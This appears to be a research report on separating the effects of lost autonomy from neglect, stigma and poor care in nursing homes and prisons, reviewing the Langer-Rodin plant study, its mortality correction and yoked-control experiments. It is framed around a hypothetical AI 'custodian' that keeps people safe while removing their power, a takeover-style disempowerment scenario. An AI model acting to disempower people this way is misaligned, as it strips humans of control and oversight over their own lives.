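# Separating the effects of lost autonomy from those of neglect, stigma and poor care in institutions

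## What institutions take away together, and what a study must separate

People who live in nursing homes, psychiatric wards, children's homes and prisons often have worse health and lower wellbeing than people outside. *A realist review of the contribution of person-centred cultures* reports that depression is considerably more common in nursing homes than among older people in general. *Mental and physical health morbidity among people in prisons* (Favril, Rich and colleagues, 2024) describes poor health as typical of people who go to prison. People often cite findings like these as evidence that losing control over one's own life is harmful in itself.

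Low wellbeing among people in institutions is weak evidence that losing control harms them, because control is only one of the things a resident loses. Someone who enters a nursing home after a fall no longer decides when to get up or what to eat. She may also get hurried care from staff with too many residents to look after. Her old neighbors may start to treat her as someone who can no longer make decisions, and the fall has already left her in worse health than most people her age. Any one of these could lower her wellbeing on its own.

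Classic accounts of institutions describe several losses that happen together. *Extracts from Erving Goffman*, which includes parts of his 1961 book *Asylums*, defines a "total institution" as a place where many people in the same situation live and work, cut off from wider society, under formal administration. Officials impose the daily schedule, and everyone in a group does the same thing together. Newcomers also go through what Goffman called "a series of abasements, degradations, humiliations", so they lose control and social standing at about the same time. Prisoners can face a similar combination of losses even when the prison meets their basic material needs. *Pains of Imprisonment* (Sykes, 1996) describes such prisoners losing liberty, possessions and services, heterosexual relationships and personal safety.

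Barton (1976), in *Institutional Neurosis*, gave that name to a condition of apathy, lost initiative and submissiveness among patients in mental hospitals. He called its cause uncertain and listed eight factors associated with it:

- isolation from life beyond the hospital
- idleness that the hospital imposes
- brutality and bullying
- bossy staff
- separation from friends, belongings and personal occasions
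- medication
- the mood of the ward
- poor prospects of a home, work or friends after discharge

Bossiness clearly takes control away from patients, and idleness partly reflects the same loss, while brutality and heavy medication are bad care. Barton proposed a remedy for each of the eight factors, but if staff adopted them all and their patients improved, they would not know which remedy had worked.

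An AI custodian is a hypothetical AI that keeps people safe and provided for but leaves them no power over their situation. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes a similar "zookeeper" future from Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) counts a similar outcome, permanent disempowerment amid material prosperity, among existential catastrophes. A competent custodian would take away control without neglecting anyone, so we can use the record of human institutions to predict life under it only to the extent that loss of control, rather than bad care, caused the harm.

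### The factors, one at a time

*Lost autonomy* means that someone else makes decisions about a person's life, whether or not those decisions are good. A resident who has to eat breakfast at half past seven because of the kitchen rota has lost autonomy over breakfast, even if that time suits her.

*Care quality* is how well the people around a person meet her needs for food, safety, medicine, attention and lasting relationships. A resident has better care if an aide who knows her helps her dress every morning than if a different stranger does it each week. *Neglect* is care so poor that basic physical or emotional needs go unmet, as when nobody comes to help her to the toilet. Neglect is common enough to distort any comparison between institutions and ordinary homes. *Status and influencing factors of elder neglect by geriatric nursing assistants* cites pooled estimates that neglect affects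 11.6% of older people in institutions and 4.2% in the community. It also cites a Norwegian survey of 3,693 staff in 100 nursing homes, in which 46.9% admitted at least one case of neglect in the past year. For elder abuse in institutions more broadly, *The prevalence of elder abuse in institutional settings* (Yon, Ramiro-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2018) puts the share of staff who admitted it at 64.2%.

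*Stigma* is being devalued, by others or by oneself, because of a label such as patient or prisoner. For example, a landlord may turn an applicant away on learning that he once stayed in a psychiatric ward, and the applicant may believe the landlord is right. *Selection* means that people who enter institutions already differ from those who do not. The woman who fell would probably have had a hard year at home too.

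Lost autonomy and poor care overlap in practice. United Nations guidelines on closing institutions for disabled people list lack of control over day-to-day decisions among the defining elements of an institution, along with segregation and rigid routine. *The Depths of Elder Abuse* classes fixed mealtimes as structural abuse, along with inadequate space and the lack of free access to a bathroom. Being unable to reach a bathroom is both a loss of control and an unmet need, but a fixed mealtime with decent food and help at the table is only a loss of control. If a researcher records fixed mealtimes as abuse, lost autonomy becomes part of the measure of bad care, and no later analysis of that measure can separate the two.

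### Why control might matter at all

Control has *instrumental value* when it gets a person better outcomes. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, Scanlon (2013) gives the example of ordering one's own food in a restaurant, which makes the diner more likely to get a meal they like. This value depends on the circumstances. If the menu is in a language the diner cannot read, it may be better to let someone else order.

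*Intrinsic value* is the worth of control to a person when the outcomes would be the same without it. Scanlon gives two further reasons for wanting a choice that help explain this value. First, a present means something different when the giver picked it out. Second, where people generally expect adults to decide certain things for themselves, an adult who is not allowed to lacks the standing of a competent person, in her own eyes or in other people's. Experiments also suggest that people place some intrinsic value on control. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014), a large majority of subjects valued the right to decide beyond its practical benefit. In *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017), subjects gave up money to choose for themselves instead of delegating to an algorithm. These experiments measured how much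 people would give up to keep control, not how badly they fare without it.

Scanlon's point about standing also complicates the plan to remove control without adding stigma. If refusing a person a choice signals to everyone that she is incompetent, the refusal itself causes some stigma. A study can separate the two only where losing control doesn't imply incompetence, for instance because a lottery decides who loses it.

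### The quantity to estimate

Let $Y(a, c, s)$ be the wellbeing that a person would have under three conditions. The first entry, $a$, is 1 if someone has removed her control and 0 if she keeps it; $c$ is the level of care and $s$ the level of stigma. The quantity wanted is

$$D = E[\,Y(1, \text{good}, \text{none}) - Y(0, \text{good}, \text{none})\,]$$

where $E$ stands for the average over a population. In words, $D$ is the expected difference in wellbeing between having control removed and keeping it, when everyone gets good care and nobody suffers stigma. A negative $D$ means that losing control does harm by itself. This is the *direct effect of lost autonomy*, fixed at one particular level of care and stigma. Statisticians call such a quantity a controlled direct effect. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines it by treating the cause and the intermediate variable as two factors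 that an experimenter could set, one after the other, to any value.

The *total effect of custody* is the change in wellbeing when a person enters custody and everything else changes as it usually does:

$$T = E[\,Y(1, C_1, S_1) - Y(0, C_0, S_0)\,]$$

Here $C_1$ and $S_1$ are the care and stigma that she would experience in custody, and $C_0$ and $S_0$ are those she would experience outside. $T$ can be positive while $D$ is negative. A man who sleeps rough and misses his medication may be better off confined to a well-run ward, even if he hates being confined. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives a medical example with the same structure. A birth-control pill may promote blood clots directly, but it also prevents pregnancies, which promote clots too. The pill could therefore raise or lower a woman's overall risk, depending on how likely she was to become pregnant.

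The total effect is the right number for deciding whether to admit the man to that ward, but not for predicting what happens when people lose control over their lives and still receive good care.

The direct effect of lost control also depends on the level of care. Pearl describes a drug that, for one patient, works only in combination with aspirin, so it has no effect when aspirin is held at zero but does when aspirin is held at a normal dose. Pearl writes that the fixed level "should be chosen carefully to represent the target policy". An alternative definition, the natural direct effect, would hold care at whatever level each person had before entering custody. For somebody neglected at home, this would measure the effect of lost control under neglect, which is of little use for assessing an arrangement that neglects nobody.

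### A worked example

The numbers below are invented average wellbeing scores, from 0 to 100, for the same kind of people in four situations without stigma.

| | Good care | Poor care |
|---|---|---|
| Control kept | 80 | 60 |
| Control removed | 74 | 30 |

Losing control lowers the score by 6 points under good care and by 30 under poor care. The instrumental value of control explains the difference. A person who still runs her own life can respond to bad care by complaining, changing helpers or buying her own food, and she loses these options when she loses control.

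Suppose a researcher compares people who live at home with good support (80) to residents of a bad institution (30). Attributing the whole 50-point gap to lost autonomy would overstate the direct effect of that loss under good care more than eightfold.

Subtracting the harm of poor care from the 50-point total isolates the effect of lost control only if that harm is measured among people who have already lost control. Poor care lowers scores by 20 points when people keep control and by 44 when they do not, an average of 32. Subtracting 32 from 50 leaves 18, three times the true figure of 6. The 18 is the average of the effects of lost control under good care (6) and under poor care (30), and it describes neither situation. Subtracting 44 gives the correct 6, but to know the 44, a researcher has to observe people who lack control and are well cared for, and could then compare them with the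 80 directly.

The difficulty comes from *interaction*, meaning that the joint effect of two causes differs from the sum of their separate effects. If the bottom right cell held 54 instead of 30, poor care would lower the score by 20 points with or without control. The raw gap would be 26, and subtracting 20 would give the correct 6. In *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) similarly explain that when a total effect is split into parts, interaction gives the direct effect a different value at each level of the intermediate variable, and subtracting one of those values from the total leaves a remainder with no meaningful causal interpretation.

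The subtraction could also underestimate the harm of lost control. Perhaps hungry people hardly mind having no choice of food, while well-fed people mind it a great deal. If the scores with and without control were 80 and 60 under good care, but 50 and 46 under poor care, losing control would lower the score by 20 points under good care and only 4 under poor care. The raw gap between 80 and 46 is 34, and subtracting the average harm of poor care, 22, leaves 12, well short of the true 20 under good care. So evidence from badly run institutions sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the harm of lost control in well-run ones, unless something is known about how the two causes combine.

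### Selection, random assignment and mediation

All four cells of the example held the same kind of people, but real institutions differ in whom they hold. *The Experimental Ideal*, a textbook chapter on experiments, introduces this problem by asking whether hospitals make people healthier. In a 2005 American survey that scored health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor), people who had spent a night in hospital during the past year averaged 2.79 and everyone else 2.07. This gap combines the effect of hospital on the people who went with how much worse their health would have been than other people's even if they had stayed at home. The chapter calls this second part selection bias, and it can be large enough to hide a real benefit and make hospitals seem harmful.

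Many prisoners' mental disorders may predate their imprisonment. *Mental disorders and criminal legal involvement* reports at least one of the mental disorders it examined in about 42% of people in prison, compared with 37% of people in the community who had criminal legal involvement in the past year and 24% of people who had none. Most of the difference between prisoners and people with no such involvement therefore also appears among people living in the community, although some of them may have been locked up for part of the year. Examining people on arrival, as *Psychiatric Diagnosis at Prison Admission* does, is another way to find out which disorders they already had.

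Unadjusted comparisons sometimes favor the institution. *Prevalence and Correlates of Depressive Symptoms and Cognitive Impairment in Elderly People* compared 6,348 people over 65 and found that depressive symptoms were less common in nursing homes (2.0%) than in the community (3.9%). Cognitive impairment, however, was much more common in nursing homes, at 46.3% versus 8.9% among people aged 65 to 74. Good care might explain the lower rate of depressive symptoms, but so might differences in who enters nursing homes or in how well impaired people can report their mood.

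*Random assignment* deals with selection by using chance to decide which conditions each person gets. In large enough groups, this balances every characteristic, including unmeasured ones. Statistical adjustment, the usual substitute, compares people who are alike in recorded characteristics such as age and diagnosis. *Confounding* remains if an unrecorded characteristic, such as a lack of family, both leads to people entering institutions and makes them unhappy.

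A lottery for places in an institution would remove selection, but the winners would lose control and also get new care and a new label, so the lottery would measure the total effect of admission. To measure the direct effect of lost control, a study must randomly assign control itself while keeping care the same. Pearl's condition for estimating a direct effect from an experiment is random assignment of both the cause and the intermediate variable.

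When only the total effect is available, researchers often turn to *mediation analysis*, which tries to estimate how much of that effect passes through a mediator, a step on the path from cause to outcome. Care is a mediator if custody worsens it and worse care lowers wellbeing. Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, give the example of a course that prepares students for college partly by raising their self-awareness. Isolating that part would mean comparing the course with a version that leaves self-awareness untouched, which no one can observe. Randomizing the course does not randomize self-awareness, just as randomizing custody would not randomize care. Inside an institution, the residents who get the worst care may be the ones who are hardest to look after, so selection could still bias the estimate of care's effect. In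 a review of mediation studies published in leading psychology and psychiatry journals from 2013 to 2018, Nguyen and colleagues found that fewer than 4% used methods built for causal questions of this kind.

Losing control can also mean different things, such as a fixed mealtime, a locked door or a court order to take medication, and there is no reason to expect these to do equal harm. Igelström and colleagues note that when an exposure comes in several versions with different effects, a study estimates an average of those effects.

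### Strategies for pulling the causes apart

An experiment that assigned people to all four cells would be unethical, because two of them involve poor care. Researchers have therefore had to study parts of the table using different methods.

- Vary control and hold care fixed. Staff give some residents decisions to make and leave the food, the nursing and the building as they were, or clinicians keep some patients under compulsion for longer than others with the same clinical contact. The strictest form is the *yoked design*, in which two subjects receive the same events but only one of them controls the events. This route leads most directly to $D$, though the amount of control that changes hands is often small.
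- Vary care and hold custody fixed. Children stay in the same kind of institution while the quality of their care improves. The comparison runs along the bottom row of the table and reveals how much of the harm better care can undo. It does not measure lost autonomy.
- Remove selection. If admission depends partly on which doctor happens to be on duty, similar patients end up inside and outside almost by chance. The result is a total effect, for patients whose cases were close enough that doctors would disagree.
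- Measure stigma separately. Researchers ask people who have been through compulsory treatment about shame and discrimination as well as coercion, and then check which of these goes with later wellbeing. The method relies on adjustment, so confounding remains possible.
- Observe custody under good conditions. A humane prison comes close to the bottom left cell, control removed and care good, which bad institutions leave empty. The difficulty is finding comparable people for the cell above it, who get equally good care and are free.

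## Nursing-home residents given choices and a plant to tend

The best-known attempt to give nursing-home residents more control without changing their care took place in Hamden, Connecticut, in 1973. Langer and Rodin (1976), in *The Effects of Choice and Enhanced Personal Responsibility for the Aged*, suspected that residents were frail partly because they had almost no decisions to make, and that giving some decisions back might reverse the damage. According to Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010), nearly every introductory psychology course in the United States teaches the study.

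### Two floors and two messages

Langer and Rodin chose two floors of the home because their residents were similar, and randomly assigned a treatment to each floor. The two groups totaled 91 people. Residents who were bedridden or could not communicate did not take part.

The home's administrator called a meeting in the lounge of each floor. On the fourth floor, the administrator stressed that residents were responsible for themselves. They could decide matters such as where to meet guests and which activities to join, and each had a plant to look after. On the second floor, the administrator stressed that the staff were responsible for the residents. Each of these residents also got a plant, but the staff looked after it.

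The happiness scores come from a single question, "How happy would you say you were in general?", with answers on an eight-point scale. The researchers measured happiness one week before the meetings and again three weeks after them. The World Database of Happiness, in *Correlational findings*, lists the averages:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth floor (residents responsible) | 6.31 | 6.65 | +0.34 |
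| Second floor (staff responsible) | 5.99 | 5.84 | −0.15 |

The two changes differ by 0.49 points, which is *statistically significant*. If the messages had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large less than 5% of the time. Fourth-floor residents also did better on questionnaire ratings and behavioral observations of alertness and active participation.

The happiness scores cover only 45 of the 91 residents. If the residents who gave no answer reacted differently to the meetings, the averages are misleading, and nobody can check whether they did. The fourth floor was also 0.32 points happier than the second before the meetings, which is almost as much as it later gained. Nearly a third of the 0.49-point difference between the two floors' changes comes from the second floor getting less happy.

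### The deaths and the correction

The study owes much of its fame to what the same researchers reported in 1977, when they went back after 18 months. Nurses' ratings and health measures still favored the fourth floor, and so did the number of deaths. Green (2014), a psychologist at York University in Toronto, set out the counts from the paper:

| | Died | Survived | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
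| Fourth floor (residents responsible) | 7 | 40 | 15% |
| Second floor (staff responsible) | 13 | 31 | 30% |

The share of residents who died was twice as high on the other floor as in the plant-tending group, but the numbers of survivors were closer, at 31 and 40. Popular accounts have misreported these figures. Grierson, in *What If Age is Nothing But a Mind-Set?*, wrote that twice as many people in the plant-tending group were still alive.

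The 1977 paper reported a z-score of 3.14 for the difference in deaths. A z-score measures how far a result lies from "no difference", in units of the typical chance variation. If there were no real effect, a z-score at least as far from zero as 3.14 would occur in about one in 600 studies. A year later the journal printed a correction. As Hall quotes it in *Hotels and houseplants*, the right value was 1.73 and the outcome was "only marginally significant". With no real effect, a z-score at least as far from zero as 1.73 would occur in about one in 12 studies.

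We can check the correction from the counts. Write $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the shares who died on the fourth and second floors, $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the numbers of residents, and $\bar p$ for the overall share who died, which is 20 out of 91. Then

$$z = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}} = \frac{0.2955 - 0.1489}{0.0869} = 1.69$$

Green ran the equivalent chi-square test and got 2.84, which is the square of this z. Significance at the 5% level requires 3.84. The paper used a less common test, which first applies an arcsine transformation to the proportions. This test gives 1.70 on the exact counts and 1.73 on percentages rounded to 15 and 30, so rounding probably explains the published figure. No standard method gives a value near 3.14.

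The result is also very sensitive to single deaths. With six deaths on the fourth floor instead of seven, and one more on the second, z would be 2.19 and the difference would count as significant. With eight deaths on the fourth floor and one fewer on the second, z would be 1.18 and the difference would have drawn little attention.

### What a z of 1.73 means

The correction does not justify Hall's conclusion that "there was no true effect on mortality". A result that misses the 5% significance threshold is compatible with no effect, but also with many real ones. The 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 2 percentage points more deaths on the fourth floor to 32 points fewer. That range includes both zero and a larger benefit than most medicines provide.

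Comparing how well the data fit an effect and no effect also shows how much the correction matters. With a z of 3.14, the best-fitting effect makes the data about 140 times as probable as if the messages did nothing. With the corrected z of 1.73, the ratio is about 4.5, and that is an upper limit because nobody predicted the best-fitting effect in advance. Someone who initially thought it unlikely that a talk and a houseplant would prevent deaths should still think so after seeing these counts, though a little less firmly.

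### Why small studies exaggerate

*Statistical power* is the chance that a study will find a statistically significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. Low power makes it easy to miss real effects. It also makes significant results too large, because only a large difference can pass the threshold in a small study.

If taking responsibility cut the 18-month death rate from 30% to 25%, that would be a large effect for one meeting and a plant. But with 47 people on one floor and 44 on the other, the standard error of the difference is about 9 points, so the observed difference must reach about 18 points to be statistically significant. Only about 8% of such studies would find a significant difference. Those differences would average about 22 points in size, more than four times the true 5, and about one in 13 would wrongly suggest that responsibility raises the death rate.

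Gelman, Carlin and colleagues give a more extreme example in *The Statistical Crisis in Science*, with a power of 6%. In that example, a statistically significant estimate is at least nine times too large and has a 24% chance of having the wrong sign.

Detecting a 5-point drop with 80% power would take about 1,250 residents in each group. Even if the true effect were the nearly 15 points observed, a study of this size would reach significance only about 40% of the time.

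The mortality gap was not statistically significant, but an arithmetic error made it seem so. Green doubts that the journal would have published the corrected result, with its p-value above 0.08. If he is right, the 15-point gap was published because it seemed significant, and a smaller one would have gone unpublished. So we should expect the true effect on deaths, if there is one, to be well below 15 points. The same caution applies to the happiness result, which was significant but came from only 45 people.

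### One random choice between two floors

The researchers randomly chose which floor would hear which message, but all of these calculations treat the 91 residents as if each had been randomly assigned separately. Hall explains that assigning whole floors was meant to stop neighbors from comparing what they had been told, which was a reasonable worry. But anything else that differed between the floors could have produced the result. Hall suggests that fitter people may live higher up, or that one floor may have had more sunlight or more diligent staff.

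Langer and Rodin chose floors with similar residents, which makes a difference in fitness a less likely explanation for the results but doesn't rule out differences in staff or sunlight. The floors could also diverge later. Over 18 months, a floor might lose a good head nurse or have a bad flu outbreak, which would affect everyone there together. If the fourth floor was going to have fewer deaths for such a reason, there was a 50% chance that it would also be the floor given plants to tend.

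Statisticians account for this by estimating how much of the variation in an outcome lies between groups rather than between individuals within a group. With about 45 people per floor, the z of 1.69 for deaths falls to about 1.4 if even 1% of the variation was between floors. If 5% was, z falls to about 0.9, an unremarkable result. Two floors are too few to estimate the actual share.

So the correction is the less serious of the two problems. Larger floors would have given a larger z, but the study would still have compared only one floor with another. Assigning many floors or many homes at random would fix this.

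### What else the messages changed

Suppose that the messages did cause the difference. It would still be unclear how much of it came from control, because the fourth floor received several things at once:

- choices about daily life
- a living thing to look after, which gives a resident a task and some light exercise
- encouragement from the person in charge of the home
- an implied judgment that residents were competent to run their own lives

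The last of these matters for separating control from stigma. Scanlon's point about standing was that denying an adult a choice can mark her as incompetent. The administrator did something similar in public by telling residents on one floor that they could look after themselves and residents on the other that staff would do it for them. In the notation of the direct effect, the experiment changed $a$ and probably $s$ too.

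Care may also have changed. Residents just told that they are responsible for themselves may ask for more, and staff may find livelier residents more rewarding to spend time with. If so, part of the benefit came from better care brought about by the extra control, and that part counts towards control's instrumental value. A yoked design, such as the one Richard Schulz used in his experiment with student visitors, can separate the effects of control from those of the pleasant things that come with it.

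It is also unclear whether the second floor was a neutral comparison. If residents there had always assumed that staff would take care of everything, the speech changed little, and the experiment measured the benefit of *gaining* some control. If the speech made them feel more helpless, the experiment partly measured the harm of *losing* control, which is closer to this report's question. The small fall in happiness on the second floor fits the second reading, but a fall of 0.15 points could easily be chance. A third floor that heard no speech would have helped distinguish the two.

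### The bird-feeder study and other repeats

Banziger and Roush (1983) did include a group that heard no speech. They worked with 40 nursing-home residents in Ohio, in three groups. The head administrator told one group to care for themselves and make their own decisions, and gave them responsibility for bird feeders at their windows. Another group heard that their happiness was the staff's responsibility. The third group received no message. The World Database of Happiness gives the ratings from two weeks before and three weeks after:

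| | Residents' own ratings (7-point scale) | Staff ratings (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and bird feeder | 4.07 → 5.42 | 5.86 → 7.43 |
| Staff responsible | 3.61 → 3.69 | 4.92 → 5.84 |
| No message | 3.83 → 3.67 | 4.50 → 6.25 |

The residents' own ratings look like strong confirmation. Happiness rose by 1.35 points in the responsibility group and hardly changed in the other two. Residents who were told that staff were responsible for them did no worse than those who were told nothing. This suggests that the speech about staff did no harm on the second floor in Connecticut either, and that the difference between the groups came from what the responsibility group gained.

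The staff ratings do not support this. They rose by 1.57 points in the responsibility group and by 1.75 in the group that received no message, so on their own they would suggest that the bird feeders had no effect. Staff may have rated everyone more generously the second time, or something else in the home may have improved.

The 1.35 points call for caution for two more reasons. With about 13 people per group, only a very large rise could stand out from chance, so the figure is even more likely to be exaggerated than the one from Connecticut. Also, as the database describes the study, only the responsibility group got bird feeders. Watching birds is pleasant whoever fills the feeder, so the view alone may have contributed to the rise. Langer and Rodin avoided this problem by giving plants to both floors.

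Hutchison, Carstensen and Silberman (1983) studied the same idea in *Generalized Effects of Increasing Personal Control of Residents in a Nursing Facility*, which appeared in the same year as the bird-feeder study. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* describes an experiment that measured perceived competence and self-esteem in two groups of 14 residents. One group heard a message about personal control and got real opportunities to exercise it, so the treatment again combined a speech with actual choices. The other group heard about the home's commitment to caring for them.

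A later houseplant study combined choice with even more other influences. Greenhouse Grower's *Study* reports that 18 residents of assisted-living communities chose plants and pots in a weekly two-hour class with instructors and other residents. If they felt better after four weeks, the social contact could explain it as easily as the choosing.

These studies add less support than their number suggests. Gelman (2017), in *The Failure of Null Hypothesis*, notes that journals were long reluctant to publish direct replications, so researchers ran "conceptual" ones, which test the same idea in a new form and are open to the same problems as the original. Swapping the plant for a bird feeder is an example. A second small study with a bundled message can repeat the first study's mistakes along with its result. Repeating the original procedure in dozens of homes, and randomly assigning each home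 a message, would settle the matter.

### Coyne's criticism and the case for the defense

James Coyne, a clinical psychologist and emeritus professor at the University of Pennsylvania, attacked the study in a blog post summarized by McKnight's, a trade publication for long-term care. He sees it as typical of the 1970s, when prominent psychologists ran striking experiments with few participants and weak controls, and admits he did some of this work himself. He also complains that almost nobody noticed the correction; by his count, 848 scholarly works had cited the plant study and only six had cited the erratum. He suspects the original claim persisted because Langer kept promoting it and because people want to believe they can think themselves into better health.

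Coyne is right about the correction, and textbooks should not present the mortality claim as an established finding. His suggestion about why people believe the claim doesn't bear on whether it is true. He also suggests that any benefit may come from the way plants and pets change people's behavior. Someone with a plant to water gets up, carries a can and bends down. The experiment cannot rule out this alternative to the idea that control itself improves health, because only the fourth-floor residents did the watering.

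McKelvie (2014) defended the study on a mailing list for psychology teachers. He reread both papers after the criticism appeared and found no serious errors in the method. He noted that the raters did not know which condition residents were in, and that Langer and Rodin had said the death rates surprised them and admitted that they did not know everything about the patients. After Green posted the recalculation, McKelvie accepted that Green had made a good case about the deaths, but replied that deaths were only a small part of the outcomes.

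That reply is partly convincing. The correction does not affect the 1976 results, which point the same way across self-reports, ratings and observed behavior. The experiment can also fairly be judged apart from Langer's later work on mind and healing. *7 steps to junk science that can achieve worldly success* criticizes one article from that later work for its statistics and its reading of other research.

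But the earlier results share the problem of the two floors. The measures all come from the same people on the same floors, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. A kinder nurse on the fourth floor would improve every one of them. McKelvie also remarked that the researchers could have analyzed their many measures jointly instead of one at a time. Testing each outcome separately makes it more likely that at least one will be significant by chance. It is also difficult to keep raters unaware of the conditions when staff water the plants on only one floor.

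The 1976 findings make it somewhat more likely than not that the fourth-floor treatment raised residents' spirits for a few weeks. They provide much less evidence about how large the effect was or which part of the treatment produced it.

### Control in different care settings

A larger survey, *Feeling in control*, casts doubt on the usual assumption that moving into an institution means losing control. It compares older people in England in three settings: care homes, extra care housing (private flats with care staff on site) and their own homes with visiting carers. After adjustment for age, self-rated health and ability to manage daily activities, people in care homes felt about as much in control of their daily lives as people in extra care housing, and both groups felt more in control than people who received care at home.

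Good care can increase a person's control when she needs help to carry out her decisions. A woman who needs help to get out of bed, and whose carer comes at nine, stays in bed until nine even though she owns the house. In a care home, she can ring a bell for help when she wants to get up.

The people surveyed were not randomly assigned to live at home or in an institution, so confounding remains possible despite the three adjustments. People may also lower their expectations after moving in, and then report plenty of control over the few decisions left to them. Still, the finding is a reason for caution about any study that uses "lives in an institution" as a stand-in for "has lost control". If people at home feel less in control, comparing the two settings could get the sign of the effect wrong.

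Within institutions, the effects of control and care are also hard to separate. In *Exercising Choice in Long-Term Residential Care*, Armstrong and Daly (2017) argue that residents' choices depend partly on whether staff can build relationships with them, and that responding to individual wishes conflicts with routine and safety. An aide who has ten minutes per resident cannot offer much choice about when to bathe. Homes that give residents more choice will therefore tend to have more staff, and their residents may be happier because of the staffing. To separate these effects, a survey would have to compare homes that have the same number of staff but give residents different amounts of choice.

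## Equal benefits with and without control: student visits, infant monkeys and paid decisions

Comparing homes with the same number of staff would still leave differences in care, because aides in one home may chat while they help residents dress and aides in another may work in silence. A yoked design removes such differences. The experimenter pairs up the subjects and lets one member of each pair decide when an event happens. The same event also happens to her partner, who has no say. Both get the same events in the same amounts, so any later difference between them should come from having control.

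Psychologists used the design to study learned helplessness. One animal could switch off an electric shock, while its partner received the same shocks but could not stop them. In *Controllability affects endocrine response of adolescent male rats to stress*, rats that could control the shocks had lower levels of a stress hormone than rats that could not, but only after repeated sessions. A generous custodian would supply food, company and comfort rather than shocks, so the relevant experiments here are those that use pleasant events.

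Even a yoked design can change predictability and timing along with control. A woman who decides when her visitor comes also knows when he will come, and her yoked partner may not. Someone who orders a meal does so when she is hungry, while her partner gets the same meal at the same moment, hungry or not. The two receive equal care if we count meals, but a meal is worth less to someone who isn't hungry. That part of the difference comes from the instrumental value of control, and a custodian that was good at noticing hunger could remove it without giving up any power.

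### Student visitors in a retirement home

In 1976 the psychologist Richard Schulz published an experiment that separated control from predictability. He randomly assigned 40 residents of a retirement home to four groups of ten. Undergraduates visited three of the groups for about two months. He matched the number and length of visits across those three groups, so they differed only in what the residents knew and decided about the visits.

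| Group | Visits | Knew when visits would come | Decided how often and how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Predictable | Yes | Yes | No |
| Random | Yes | No | No |
| No visits | No | | |

Write $W$ for a group's average wellbeing at the end. The full benefit of having visits under one's own control then splits into three parts:

$$W_{\text{control}} - W_{\text{none}} = (W_{\text{control}} - W_{\text{predictable}}) + (W_{\text{predictable}} - W_{\text{random}}) + (W_{\text{random}} - W_{\text{none}})$$

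The first bracket is the benefit of control to someone who already knows the schedule. The second is the benefit of knowing the schedule, and the third is the benefit of unannounced visits. If researchers compared only a group that controlled the visits with a group visited at random, they would measure the first two together and probably call the sum the effect of control.

Schulz measured the residents' health, mood and activity. The control and predictable groups did better than the other two, but the control group did no better than the predictable group. Residents whose visitors came unannounced did about as well as those who had no visitors. So the residents benefited from predictable visits, and Schulz detected no further benefit from letting them decide on the visits themselves.

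If that is right, a custodian could give people most of the benefit by announcing its plans and keeping to them. However, ten residents per group is too few to show that control adds nothing. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is very large, about 1.3 standard deviations. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) If control added half a standard deviation, a worthwhile gain, the study would find a significant difference less than one time in five. The comparison is therefore good evidence against a huge extra benefit from control, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

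Predictability may also have helped these residents partly because they controlled other things. A woman who knows that a student is coming at three on Thursday can wash her hair, save up a story or skip a card game. A person who could arrange nothing could still enjoy looking forward to the visit but couldn't plan for it. Schulz varied control over the visits and left the rest of the residents' lives as they were, so the results for his predictable group may not apply to people who have a timetable but no control over anything else.

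### After the visits stopped

Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up the residents 24, 30 and 42 months after the experiment ended and published the results in 1978. They found no lasting benefit. The control and predictable groups, which had gained from the visits, declined steeply once the visits stopped, while the residents who had not gained stayed fairly stable.

Langer and Rodin had reported the opposite a year earlier for residents given choices and a plant, and Schulz and Hanusa tried to explain the contrast. In Connecticut, the administrator had told residents they were responsible for themselves, which was still true after the researchers left. Schulz's residents had something good to count on only because a student kept visiting, and they lost it when the visits ended. They had no reason to credit themselves with any lasting ability. The experiment may also have raised their expectations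 and then disappointed them, which is an ethical problem for anyone planning a similar study.

The explanation is plausible, but the long-term results from Connecticut came from two floors of one home and are too weak to need much explanation. Chance may also account for some of the decline, because part of the early lead in groups of ten was probably luck and would tend to disappear in later measurements.

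The control and predictable groups both declined after losing company they had learned to rely on. The control group also lost its control over the visits, but the predictable group never had any and declined too, so the decline is weak evidence that losing control is harmful. The random group lost its visitors as well, but did not decline in the same way. Losing company that people rely on is a loss of care quality, which includes lasting relationships, and a custodian could avoid it by not withdrawing what it had led people to expect.

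### Infant monkeys that worked their own food supply

Schulz's residents had been adults for decades and controlled one small thing for two months. With monkeys, researchers can vary control over basic needs from early in life. Mineka, Gunnar and Champoux (1986), in *Control and Early Socioemotional Development*, studied 20 infant rhesus monkeys in five groups of four. The infants entered their assigned environments in their second month of life.

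Two "master" groups had devices that delivered food, water and treats when a monkey operated them. Two yoked groups had devices that did nothing, but whenever a monkey in a master group earned something, Mineka and colleagues gave it to the corresponding yoked group at the same moment. The fifth group lived in a standard laboratory cage, with no devices and without the variety of treats the other groups got.

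Testing began in the second half of the first year. The master monkeys showed less fear of a mechanical toy robot than the yoked monkeys, and they explored more in a playroom. Separation from their companions affected masters and yoked monkeys about equally, except that the masters seemed to cope better when the test let them do something about it. On most measures the yoked monkeys did not differ from the monkeys in the standard cage.

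Mineka and colleagues compared both groups with monkeys in a standard cage, and inferred that control had benefited the masters and that long exposure to uncontrolled treats had not harmed the yoked monkeys. But monkeys in a standard cage don't control their own lives either, whereas a wild infant chooses what to pick up and eat. Compared with a wild infant, all 12 monkeys without working devices lacked some control, and the masters had regained a little of it. Whether we call the difference between the groups a benefit of control or a harm of lacking it depends on which life we treat as normal, but the size of the difference is the same either way.

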